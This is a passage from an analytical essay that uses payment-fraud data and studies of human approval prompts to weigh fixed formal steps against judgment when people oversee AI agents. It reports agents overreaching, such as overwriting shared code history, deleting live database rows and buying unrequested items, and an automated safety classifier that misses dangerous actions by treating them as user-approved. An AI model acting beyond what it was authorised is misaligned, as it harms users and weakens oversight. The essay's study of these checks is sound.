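| Businesses would write their contracts down without the Act | 87 replies from Connecticut in 1957 | Weakly supported |
| False claims did not rise much after repeal | Enquiries about Manitoba and reports from Australia | Weakly supported |
| How many false claims the Act deterred from 1677 onwards | People who gave up on a lie left no record | Probably unknowable |

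The grades would be better if Parliament had introduced the Act in a few counties first. A company that runs AI agents can easily run a similar trial. It can log for a month which payments a proposed gate would have held, without holding any, and then switch the gate on for a randomly chosen half of its accounts. If confirmed fraud falls in that half, the company still has to check whether it rose in the other, since a thief who meets a gate on one account may move to one without a gate.

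## Do authentication requirements for payments reduce fraud or move it?

Banks have been running similar trials for about twenty years, though without random assignment. Regulators and card companies have added several compulsory steps to payments. Fraud usually fell where a step applied, but some of it moved to payments the step did not cover.

Payments offer better evidence than wills or contracts because European payment firms have to report every six months how many payments they handled, how many were fraudulent and who bore the loss. Nobody knows how many oral promises people made in 1676, or how many alleged promises were lies. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) add up the firms' figures, and their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) counts about 17 million fraudulent card payments in 2024, out of 111 billion. The authentication requirements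 also took effect on known dates, and people usually notice when money disappears from their accounts.

The records still have gaps. Thirteen countries reported no direct debit fraud for 2024, probably in part because payers can get a direct debit refunded within eight weeks without anyone having to ask whether it was fraudulent. Victims of investment scams may also take years to realise they have lost their money.

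### Chip and PIN

Before chip and PIN, thieves could easily copy a card's magnetic stripe, and shops relied mainly on cashiers to compare signatures. In the mid-2000s, British banks moved to cards with chips, which are much harder to copy. Shops began asking customers for a PIN, which replaced the cashier's judgment with a mechanical check.

At first, fraud fell by much more than it moved. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005) compares the first half of 2004 with the first half of 2005. Losses on internet, phone and mail-order purchases, where no shop could check the chip, rose from £70.2 million to £90.6 million. Total card fraud fell from £252.6 million to £219.4 million, so other card fraud fell by £53.6 million. Even if chip and PIN caused the whole increase in remote fraud, that increase offset only 38% of the fall in other fraud. Losses from copied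 cards fell by 25% and losses from lost or stolen cards by 22% in 2005 as a whole, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud says APACS*.

The offset from fraud elsewhere then grew. Finextra's *UK online banking crime rises as card and cheque fraud falls* reports that losses at British retailers fell by £146.7 million in the two years to 2006, but total card fraud fell by only about £80 million, so increases elsewhere cancelled almost half of the gain. Criminals also copied the magnetic stripes still on British cards and used the copies in countries without chip readers. In 2007, *UK card fraud on the rise* reported a 126% increase in fraud committed abroad. By 2008 total losses had reached £609.9 million, more than before chip and PIN.

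But people were also spending much more with their cards. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* (2009) puts losses at 0.12% of card spending in 2008, down from 0.14% in 2004. The later figures in this table come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body. The amounts marked "about" were calculated from reported totals and percentages.

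| Year | Remote purchase fraud | All other card fraud | Total | Loss per £100 spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | about £151m | about £354m | about £505m | 14p |
| 2008 | about £329m | about £281m | £609.9m | 12p |
| 2016 | £432.3m | £185.8m | £618.1m | 8.4p |
| 2025 | £423.5m | £171.4m | £594.9m | 5.7p |

Remote fraud more than doubled between 2004 and 2008, but it would probably have grown even without chip and PIN. ITPro's *Card-not-present fraud up 13 per cent* notes that online shopping was becoming more popular, which gave thieves more opportunities. To separate the two causes, we would need to know the rate of fraud per pound spent online before and after the change. The effect on counterfeit cards, which chips were meant to stop, is much clearer, since they accounted for only £4.7 million of losses in 2025. Banks have added many other defences since 2004, so chip and PIN doesn't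 explain all of the fall to 5.7p.

An evaluation of chip and PIN in 2005 would have found a large benefit and modest displacement, because thieves had not finished adapting. A short trial of a gate on AI agents can therefore overestimate how much fraud the gate will stop. It can also overestimate how many genuine requests the gate will block.

### Two proofs of identity

The EU's strong customer authentication rule requires payers to prove their identity in two independent ways for most electronic payments. The two proofs must be of different kinds, chosen from something only the payer knows (such as a password), something only the payer has (such as a phone) and a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). Suppose a man buys a €300 bicycle wheel online. His bank's app shows the shop's name and the price, and he approves the payment with his fingerprint on his registered phone. The app generates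 a code that works only for that amount and that shop, a feature known as dynamic linking. A thief who has only his card number cannot produce the code, and nobody can reuse it to send €3,000 elsewhere.

The rules let banks skip this step for some payments, including small contactless purchases, transfers between a customer's own accounts and payments to people the customer has listed as trusted. In 2024 payers completed the step for 64% of electronic card payments by value, but only 40% by number, mainly because so many people tap their cards in shops.

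In 2024, the fraud rate for card payments within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) was twice as high without strong authentication as with it. When the recipient's payment firm was outside the area, the rate for card payments was three times as high without strong authentication by value, and four times as high by number of payments. But for bank transfers, the rate was higher with strong authentication than without it.

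Authenticated bank transfers can have a higher fraud rate than exempt ones even if authentication reduces fraud, because the exempt transfers are mostly ones that a thief would find hard to exploit, such as moving money to one's own savings account. Suppose a bank exempts a million low-risk transfers, of which 10 are fraudulent, and requires authentication for a million riskier ones, of which 100 would otherwise be fraudulent. If authentication stops half of those 100, the remaining 50 are still five times the number among the exempt transfers.

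The same problem affects the card result, which is more favourable to authentication, and it is hard to tell which way it skews the comparison. Card payments without strong authentication include both contactless coffee purchases, which thieves rarely target, and online orders from shops abroad. In 2024 the fraud rate for all remote card payments was 0.091% by value, against 0.007% for payments in person. Card payments to recipients outside the area also had much higher fraud rates even when the payer used strong authentication, so something other than a lack of authentication must make them riskier.

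The data also allow a rough comparison between requiring a formality and relying on case-by-case judgment. Payment firms with low fraud rates may skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €500 that their software rates as low-risk. Card payments exempted for this reason had a fraud rate of 0.08 to 0.09% in 2024, close to the average for all remote card payments. The software's screening seems to have made up for the missing authentication, but perhaps only because it selected payments that were already fairly safe. A bank could test this by requiring authentication for a random half of the payments its software clears.

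The EBA (2025) concludes that strong authentication remains effective against the types of fraud it was designed for. This is probably right for stolen card details, although the published rates don't show how large the effect is. Total reported fraud still rose by 17% in 2024, to €4.2 billion, but stayed at about 0.002% of the value of payments. The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026) reported that Irish losses rose by more than a quarter in 2025.

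British banks also use two-step authentication, often with a one-time passcode sent to the customer's phone. Thieves respond by persuading customers to reveal the code, then use it to make a purchase or add the card to a digital wallet on their own phone. UK Finance credits the codes with reducing the average loss. Between 2016 and 2025, the average loss from remote purchase fraud fell from £300 to £132, but the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, so total losses hardly changed.

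### Name checks on bank transfers

British banks used to send transfers by account number without checking the recipient's name. Under a service called Confirmation of Payee, the payer's bank asks the recipient's bank whether the name and number match, and warns the payer if they don't. The payer can ignore the warning, so the check is weaker than a strict formality. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) required the six largest banking groups, which handle about 90% of transactions, to introduce the service in 2020.

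A year later the PSR reported that the relevant scams had fallen at institutions using the check and risen at those without it. Displacement alone could produce this pattern. Suppose two banks each have 100 scams a year. When one introduces the check, 20 of its scams move to the other, leaving the first bank with 80 and the second with 120. The check has prevented no scams, but a researcher who compared the two banks would conclude that it prevents a third of them.

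Some fraudsters adapted by telling victims that a new "safe" account was waiting for them at a bank that did not yet offer the check, or by coaching them to ignore the warning. But the PSR also had evidence that some customers abandoned suspicious payments, so not all of the fraud was displaced.

Covering every bank removes the first of these escape routes. In PSR's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022), the regulator ordered about 400 more firms to join the service. It estimated that this would prevent £6.5 million to £19 million of scam losses a year and cost the firms around £20 million, but thought its estimate of prevented losses was probably much too low. Four firms replied that the benefits were already shrinking as fraudsters learned to manipulate customers. According to PSR's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*, the service now reaches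 over 99% of firms that use Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers.

Thieves could still switch to another type of scam. UK Finance separates redirection scams, in which the victim means to pay someone genuine but the money goes to a thief, from malicious payee scams, in which the victim pays the intended recipient, who is a crook. A name check can warn a house buyer who is about to send a deposit to a thief posing as the solicitor. It can't help someone who buys nonexistent gold from "Harbour Gold Investments" if a company of that name really owns the account.

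Redirection scams accounted for more than half of the money lost to transfer scams in 2020 but just under a quarter in 2025, when they cost £139 million. Losses to malicious payee scams reached a record £437 million that year. Going by the published totals, annual losses from redirection fell by between £70 million and £103 million from 2020 to 2025, while losses from malicious payees rose by at least £227 million. Unless thieves who switched from redirection now steal far more than they used to, most of the increase must have another cause. UK Finance blames online platforms, where two-thirds of transfer scams begin, although its members would benefit if technology companies shared the cost of fraud.

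### When the real account holder completes every step

Malicious payee scams and many redirection scams involve payer manipulation, in which a fraudster deceives the real account holder into making the payment. For example, a woman sees an advertisement for a trading scheme and sends it £500. A website shows her a large profit, so she sends £15,000 more. She loses her money even though all the checks work correctly. She uses her own phone and fingerprint, the name matches the account, and the amount is what she intended.

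Payer manipulation, in which customers are deceived into making a payment themselves, accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in the European Economic Area in 2024, up from 65% in 2023. These transfers totalled nearly €1.9 billion, or about 44% of all reported payment fraud. The share was similar in Britain, where such transfers made up 45% of fraud losses in 2025 (£576.4 million of £1.28 billion), up from 35% in 2020. Neither figure includes people who only gave away a passcode, since the thief then makes the payment.

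Authentication can therefore show who approved a payment, but not that they understood it. How well it identifies the approver depends on the kind of proof. A passcode shows only that someone had the code, which a victim can read out over the phone. A fingerprint on a registered phone is much harder to hand over. In terms of the four functions, strong authentication leaves good evidence and protects against impostors, but the pause it creates does little to help someone who already believes the fraudster's story.

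A completed formality can count against the victim. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, compared with 38% of the losses from card fraud. The EBA and ECB suggest this may be partly because banks treat every authenticated transfer as authorised by the customer.

Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse most victims of scams over Faster Payments, up to £85,000. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, an evaluation that the regulator commissioned, found that scam losses on that system fell by around 21%, or £73 million a year. This is evidence in favour of judgment, because the rule gives banks a reason to look for suspicious payments themselves and adds no formal step for the payer.

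This policy may have moved some fraud too. The consumer organisation Which? (2026) points to a sharp increase in scams that use international transfers or transfers within the same bank, which the reimbursement rule doesn't cover. That would help explain why total losses from transfer scams rose by 19% in 2025 despite the improvement on Faster Payments.

### A payment that an agent prepares

Suppose the owner of a bakery has an AI agent prepare her payments, which she confirms in her bank's app. An email that appears to come from her flour supplier says that a company called Northgate Services now handles the supplier's billing, and gives a new account number. The agent prepares a payment of £4,800, the app shows the amount and "Northgate Services", and the owner approves it with her fingerprint.

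With strong authentication, the agent can't send the money without the owner's approval, and dynamic linking prevents anyone from changing the amount or the account after she approves them. A signed mandate could add a record of what she asked the agent to buy. But the name check still passes if the thief controls a company called Northgate Services, because it compares the name on the account with the name the agent entered, not with the supplier she meant to pay.

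She may also understand the payment less well than if she had prepared it herself, because she saw only a name and a number and not the email the agent read. A fraudster normally has to convince the person who pays, but here convincing the agent may be enough if the owner trusts its work. But an agent that compares each invoice with the last ten could notice the new account when a busy baker would not. We can't tell from the fraud rates for ordinary payments which effect is larger.

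Open banking payments are a fairly close parallel. A third-party app sets up the payment, and the account holder authenticates it with her bank. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) reports that banks still see social engineering (manipulating people rather than breaking into systems) as the main driver of fraud on these payments. The banks' feedback is anecdotal, but it fits the pattern in the European and British figures.

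Payer manipulation also changes the break-even test, in which the fixed step missed 5% of bad requests and judgment missed 30%. Suppose the step is a confirmation by the principal, which misses every request that has deceived the principal and 5% of the others. If deception accounts for more than about 22% of bad requests in that example, replacing judgment with the step is never worthwhile, however large the payment. At 22%, the step still misses fewer bad requests than judgment does (about 26% against 30%), but it also blocks twice as many genuine ones, and the resulting loss cancels the advantage. The 44% and 45% shares can't be used directly in this calculation because they measure money lost, not the number of attempts. They still suggest that an owner who adds a confirmation step should keep some other check on what the payment is for.

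That check needs information the fraudster did not supply. The bakery's software could compare the account with the one the supplier has used for years and hold the payment until the owner has phoned the supplier on a number she already had. A call of this kind would have exposed the Arup fraud.

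## Do people who must approve an AI agent's actions stop the harmful ones?

Most approval steps for AI agents need only a click, whereas a phone call to the flour supplier would make the bakery owner stop what she is doing and talk to someone. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that people who answer a series of approval requests often let the bad ones through, even though the requests are meant to serve the cautionary function by making people think before they let an action go ahead.

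### A dangerous command among harmless ones

The coding agent Claude Code used to pause by default for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on several of its plans to auto mode, in which a classifier, here a language model, checks each action and blocks those it labels dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change partly with an experiment on how well people block dangerous actions.

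Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

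The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (bottom row), or about 5%. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. A person who checks what a classifier lets through may therefore catch fewer than 13.6% of the commands it misses, although people who saw only those few prompts might have read them more closely.

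The prompt always worked as a gate, because no command could run without a click. But most testers clicked without considering the command carefully enough to make the prompt worthwhile. In the break-even test, the prompt is the fixed step and the classifier supplies the judgment. The prompt missed 86% of bad requests and the classifier missed 11%, so the prompt gave less protection whatever the stakes.

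The testers may have done worse than ordinary users would, because they had no files of their own to lose. Developers whose company's database is at risk have more reason to read what they're approving. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because customers who don't have to approve each step can leave the agent working for hours.

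The experiment also leaves out how many harmless commands each side blocked, and a checker that refused everything would have scored 100%. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, partly fills this gap. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried something dangerous that the user had not authorised.

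In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the agent overwrites the project's shared history, and the classifier takes the remark as permission. The channelling function addresses this problem by supplying a fixed sign that the principal has approved an action. A model may need that sign even if it is good at detecting dangerous actions.

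Data from real use agree with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

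Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. The earlier post calls switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The experiment neither contradicts nor supports this advice. It measured how testers behave when nobody has told them to watch for danger, and Anthropic gives no figure for how many harmful actions careful reviewers catch.

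### Fatigue, unreadable prompts and plans

The experiment showed signs of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking fastest from the start.

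Even early in a session, though, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Fatigue can explain why the share they stopped fell from 17% to 5%, but not why it started so low. Some testers were probably already in the habit of dismissing dialog boxes, and others may not have been able to tell what the command would do.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. It analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports the prompt was uninformative, because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports the user had switched prompts off. Incident reports leave out every case in which a prompt worked, so they cannot show how often people fail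 to stop harmful actions, but they do show that some prompts give even a careful reader too little information to recognise the harm.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. We can learn little from that rate alone, because most commands are harmless. If one in a hundred were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. More interestingly, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work.

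One likely reason for the gap is that users are asked to approve plans less often, since one plan can cover dozens of commands. Another is that a plan is easier to judge against the user's goal. A user who wants a faster login page can check whether a plan serves that goal, but can't easily tell whether a single command in the middle of the work does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that abstract plans and previews of file changes give approvers the richest information. Most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line, which gives approvers the least information.

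But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. Rejecting a plan disrupts little because no work has started, whereas refusing a command may stall a job that is nearly finished. The 39% therefore suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them, but not that they would notice a dangerous step. An experiment could test whether they would by planting the same dangerous command in plans and in single prompts, and varying how many harmless requests come first. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines the related question of whether 80 reviewers decide better when the interface organises the evidence around consequences.

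Many users let agents take some actions without asking for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 5% of users allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything that runs through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because an agent can write a Python program that deletes files. At some time, 62% had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

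As users gain experience, they seem to replace approving actions in advance with watching the agent and stepping in. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, and the share rises with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. This approach is sensible for code that they can restore from an earlier version, but it works badly for irreversible actions, as Summer Yue found with her inbox.

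Gomes and McPeak, who introduced a similar automatic reviewer for the coding tool Cursor, also write that people stop reading approval prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. The company behind Cursor, too, sells a product that works better with fewer interruptions, so its agreement is not quite independent evidence.

### Rules that put off the decision

People who decide badly when a prompt interrupts them might do better if they decided in advance. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who had no background in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant tried to take 18 actions, but the day's tasks required only 11. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

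One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and sent the other ten to the user. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when a prompt appeared |
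|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model decides some, user the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User writes rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they stopped 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also stopped 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

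The rules participants chose explain much of this result. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to participants, who approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants had therefore approved about nine in ten of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group when asked.

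An "ask" rule resembles a legal formality in that the action cannot happen without a click, but it leaves the decision to whoever is asked at the time. The law of wills sets out in advance what counts as a will and what happens to a document that falls short, and a testator can't waive the second witness for convenience. The person answering an "ask" prompt judges each case individually, usually in the middle of something else, after the agent has already chosen the action. The click is also weak evidence of a considered decision, since it is the quickest way to clear the prompt and return to work.

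Yan describes this as a gap between a preference and a commitment. Someone who chooses "ask" prefers to keep control but has not committed to any limit. A rule that forbids payments to a new account until the owner has phoned the supplier is a commitment. The owner still has to make that call, but a plausible request from the agent cannot change what the rule requires.

It is harder to explain why people who wrote rules beforehand approved more of the same actions. Those who chose "never" did not see the relevant prompts, so the people who did see them may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't explain the whole difference, because the rule-writing group blocked less overreach even when all the automatic refusals are counted. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data can't be used to test that idea, but participants reported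 a strong sense of control in all three designs, including the one that protected them least.

An action can also overreach without causing harm. In each group, between 84% and 100% of those who saw the prompt let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have been glad of the help. It is more troubling that participants sometimes approved actions they had said, before the task, the assistant should never take. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule later prompted them to approve or reject such an action, and they approved it in 24.

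The results for the second group cast doubt on having a model find the suspicious actions and a person decide on them. The model sent all seven overreach actions to the users, along with only three required ones, and the users then approved 46% of the overreach. Blocking every action the model flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions that the user needed. Eighteen scripted actions are too few to show that a model would do this well in general, but they do show that users can approve overreach even when a model correctly flags it.

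Yan's experiment also suggests that the number of prompts doesn't fully explain how much overreach people block. The people who answered the most prompts blocked the most overreach, and they stopped a far larger share of it than Anthropic's testers did. Their prompts described each action in plain words, with the amount or recipient, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, which gave them a reason to stay alert. But the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, and no real money or messages were at stake. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show which of these features helped.

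### What practitioners say they do

People who work with agents describe themselves as more careful than the experiments suggest. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing work with a deadline three hours away.

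In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check a request more closely when it involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, which is some evidence that approval serves the cautionary function. If they do, a high overall approval rate is not worrying, because people still take more care with dangerous requests. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved clearly dangerous commands. The survey figure may also be too high, because the respondents were volunteers reporting their own habits, and people tend to remember the prompts that made them stop.

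Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may come from tiredness or a deadline. This is a problem for Yan's suggestion that a system could detect when someone keeps approving messages to the same recipient and offer to make that approval a standing rule. If the approvals were careless, the rule would turn them into a permanent permission. Yan would have the user confirm each new rule, but that adds another prompt.

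The way the practitioners judged risk suggests a better basis for deciding when to interrupt someone. They saw writing, deleting and system-level changes as risky, but they also considered what could go wrong and whether they could undo the action. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether and how users can recover, and suggest stronger warnings or an additional confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

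### Time to think, and terms nobody reads

Lawmakers had similar trouble with the cautionary function long before AI agents existed. A cooling-off period gives a buyer a few days, typically three in the United States, to cancel certain contracts. Lawmakers introduced these periods in the 1960s and 1970s, mainly to protect people from door-to-door sellers. They expected buyers to think more clearly once the seller had left.

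*Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reports a survey of businesses that must let buyers cancel within a cooling-off period, mostly home improvement contractors and gyms. Sovern's assistants called 1,875 firms in 2010 and got answers from 200, of which 155 said they gave customers written notice of this right. Of those, 35% said buyers never cancel within the period, and nearly three quarters put cancellations at 2% or less. In an earlier survey for the Federal Trade Commission, published in 1981, none of the more than 1,400 consumers who answered questions about door-to-door and similar purchases reported using the right.

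Buyers may have cancelled rarely because few regretted their purchase. In the 1981 survey, only 28 buyers were less than very satisfied, and most of those who took no action said they weren't that dissatisfied. The right to cancel might also have discouraged the worst sellers. Sovern doubts this, because a seller who loses one sale in a hundred has little reason to change his methods. His survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because he asked sellers how often buyers cancelled and not how many buyers had regrets.

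Sovern's comparison between kinds of notice is more useful for designing an approval step. Among firms that gave only written notice of the right to cancel, 53% said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of firms that also told customers about the right in person. The difference was statistically significant, but Sovern did not assign firms to one practice or the other. One seller avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". Another mentioned the right when a customer was already hesitating, which would produce some of the same pattern even if speaking had no effect.

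This is a reason to be cautious about another of Yan's suggestions, a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action. The action goes ahead if the user doesn't look at the screen. A waiting period gives people time to reconsider, but they also need something to prompt them to do so.

Online contracts resemble approval prompts more closely, because one click both accepts the terms and lets the person continue. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part. Many shoppers were probably right to skip it, because the terms rarely matter to someone buying a photo editor. An agent's request to delete a database matters much more, but a person can approve it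 with the same single click.

People may not read what they sign even when they have just been shown why they should. Sovern describes an experiment by Debra Stark and Jessica Choplin in which many participants signed a consent form without skimming it. The researchers then revealed that the form was fake and that its terms required signers to do push-ups and give electric shocks. A third of the participants then signed the genuine form without reading it.

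### Making people show that they understood

Frischmann and Vardi (2025), in *Better Digital Contracts with Prosocial Friction-in-Design*, argue that this behaviour is learned, because companies have designed online contracting to be as fast as possible and have trained people over the years to click when prompted. They propose to abolish one-click contracts and replace ordinary assent with "demonstrably informed consent". A company would need reliable evidence that customers understood the important terms, not just that they clicked. Nancy Kim, reviewing the article in Jotwell, explains that this would replace the customer's duty to read with a duty on the company to teach.

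The proposal replaces a signature or click with a correct answer to a question about the terms. The answer is just as easy to check and is better evidence that the person thought about the matter. The obvious objection is cost, but Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) reply in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law* that companies already use such methods in online ethics training and can afford them elsewhere.

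In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) had 293 parents of young children read a learning website's privacy policy in one of six formats, then take a six-question quiz that required five correct answers to pass. With plain text alone, 17.4% passed on the first attempt, after a median reading time of ten seconds. When timed slides also covered the main points, 41.7% passed, after a median of 70 seconds.

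More friction did not always help. Another format presented the policy in timed sections, with highlighted passages and simple explanations beside them, and only 14.5% of participants passed on the first attempt. The difference between that format and the slides was reliable, but the difference between the slides and plain text did not clearly hold up after correction for multiple comparisons. Finding the format that people find clearest probably requires testing.

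Three of the formats let parents consent whatever their quiz score, and 97.3% of those who failed consented. Parents also judged their own understanding poorly. In about 85% of their exit survey answers, they agreed that they had read the policy fully or understood its terms. An approver who reports feeling well informed may therefore be wrong, and so may the practitioners in Salerno's survey.

In the other three formats, parents who failed had to review the policy and try again, and those who failed twice could not consent. By the published counts, 84 of the 151 parents in these groups (56%) never passed. As a gate, the quiz would be far too strict for routine use. In the invented example, a fixed step that blocked even 8% of genuine requests was not worth having at any stake. But the parents were paid strangers with no reason to care about the website, and they had only two attempts. A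 principal who wants her agent to act can keep trying, so the usual result would be a delay.

A quiz about a single action could also be much easier than one about a privacy policy. Suppose an agent is about to erase 2,300 emails permanently. The screen could state the consequence and have the owner type the number of messages to be erased before the command runs. An owner who thought she was removing 20 newsletters would probably notice the mistake. The step would not show that erasing the emails was wise, and an owner who had to do it every day might learn to copy the number without thinking.

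### Which approvals keep people's attention

Approvers are least attentive when requests are frequent, look like earlier harmless ones and show a technical command that the approver can't interpret. Anthropic's experiment is fairly strong evidence that these conditions together weaken attention, though it doesn't show how much each contributes. An "ask" rule brings the same weakness into a system where the user appears to have set limits.

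There is less evidence for better forms of approval, but it is mostly consistent. People push back on plans, and they blocked more actions when prompts described them in plain words. Buyers who heard about their right to cancel seem to have used it more. Parents who went through timed slides did better on a quiz than those who could skip to the end. Together, these findings favour asking people to make a small number of decisions, each covering a meaningful piece of work. Each request would describe the consequences of that work and require an answer that people can't give without reading it.

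For some actions, it may be better if the agent cannot get approval at all and the person has to act instead. Auto mode treats sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination this way, so a user who wants to do it must leave auto mode or run the command personally. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed preferred to carry out deletions by hand for similar reasons. Acting by hand takes more effort than clicking to approve, but none of these studies measured whether people make fewer mistakes that way.

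None of these studies tested the kind of approval that matters most for grave actions, a rare request to an experienced person who would bear the loss. Such a person would probably do better than the testers. But testers who had answered few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands, so a company should not assume that people will read approval requests just because they are rare.

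## What does strict enforcement of form cost?

A form that nobody can waive stops some things that people really wanted, as well as bad actions. Approving requests without reading them has the opposite fault, because it lets bad actions through.

California accepts a will without witnesses if the testator wrote it by hand. A man called Thorn wrote his will this way, but used a rubber stamp for the name of his second home, Cragthorn. In 1920 the California Supreme Court refused to accept the will. The judges thought his intent was "obvious" but "beside the question", as Horton recounts in *Partial Harmless Error for Wills* (2018).

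The requirement served a purpose, because anyone in the house could have used the stamp, while handwriting is harder to imitate. But Thorn had written the rest of the will by hand, and the court had no doubt about what he wanted. Because one word was stamped, the people he had chosen lost what the will gave them.

### People who do not learn the rule

One defence of strict form is that losses like this become rarer as people learn the rule. Kennedy doubts that everyone will learn it. Dealers on produce exchanges are highly skilled at using exact formal language, while poor consumers are likely to know almost none of it. Many business people understand their deals but never master the legal technicalities. Not mastering them can be rational, since lawyers cost money and a demand for paperwork can sour a relationship.

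A form may therefore keep blocking a larger share of genuine acts for some people than for others. An average of 2% could mean 0.5% for the four-fifths of people who use a system regularly and 8% for everyone else. In the invented break-even example, the form would be worth having for the first group's large payments but never for the second group's. A company that looks only at the average could keep a gate that works well for its finance department but badly for people who make one request a year.

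Kennedy also thinks that strict rules can widen the gap in bargaining power between people who use the legal system constantly and people with no lawyer or experience. At the extreme, one party exploits the other's ignorance. Suppose a landowner knows that a sale of land has to be in writing, but the buyer doesn't. The landowner shakes hands on a price, waits to see whether a better offer arrives, and keeps whichever deal suits him. This kind of fraud is very hard to police because the landowner only has to keep quiet.

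A company that uses AI agents could do something similar. It could let its purchasing agent order goods in ordinary conversation while its published terms say that only a signed mandate binds it. If the market price fell before delivery, the company could use the missing mandate to get out of the order. A regular supplier will know to ask for a mandate, but a new one may not. A gate prevents this if it rejects the order at once and identifies the missing step, just as a timely warning would presumably have led Thorn to write "Cragthorn" by hand.

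### Exceptions to the Statute of Frauds

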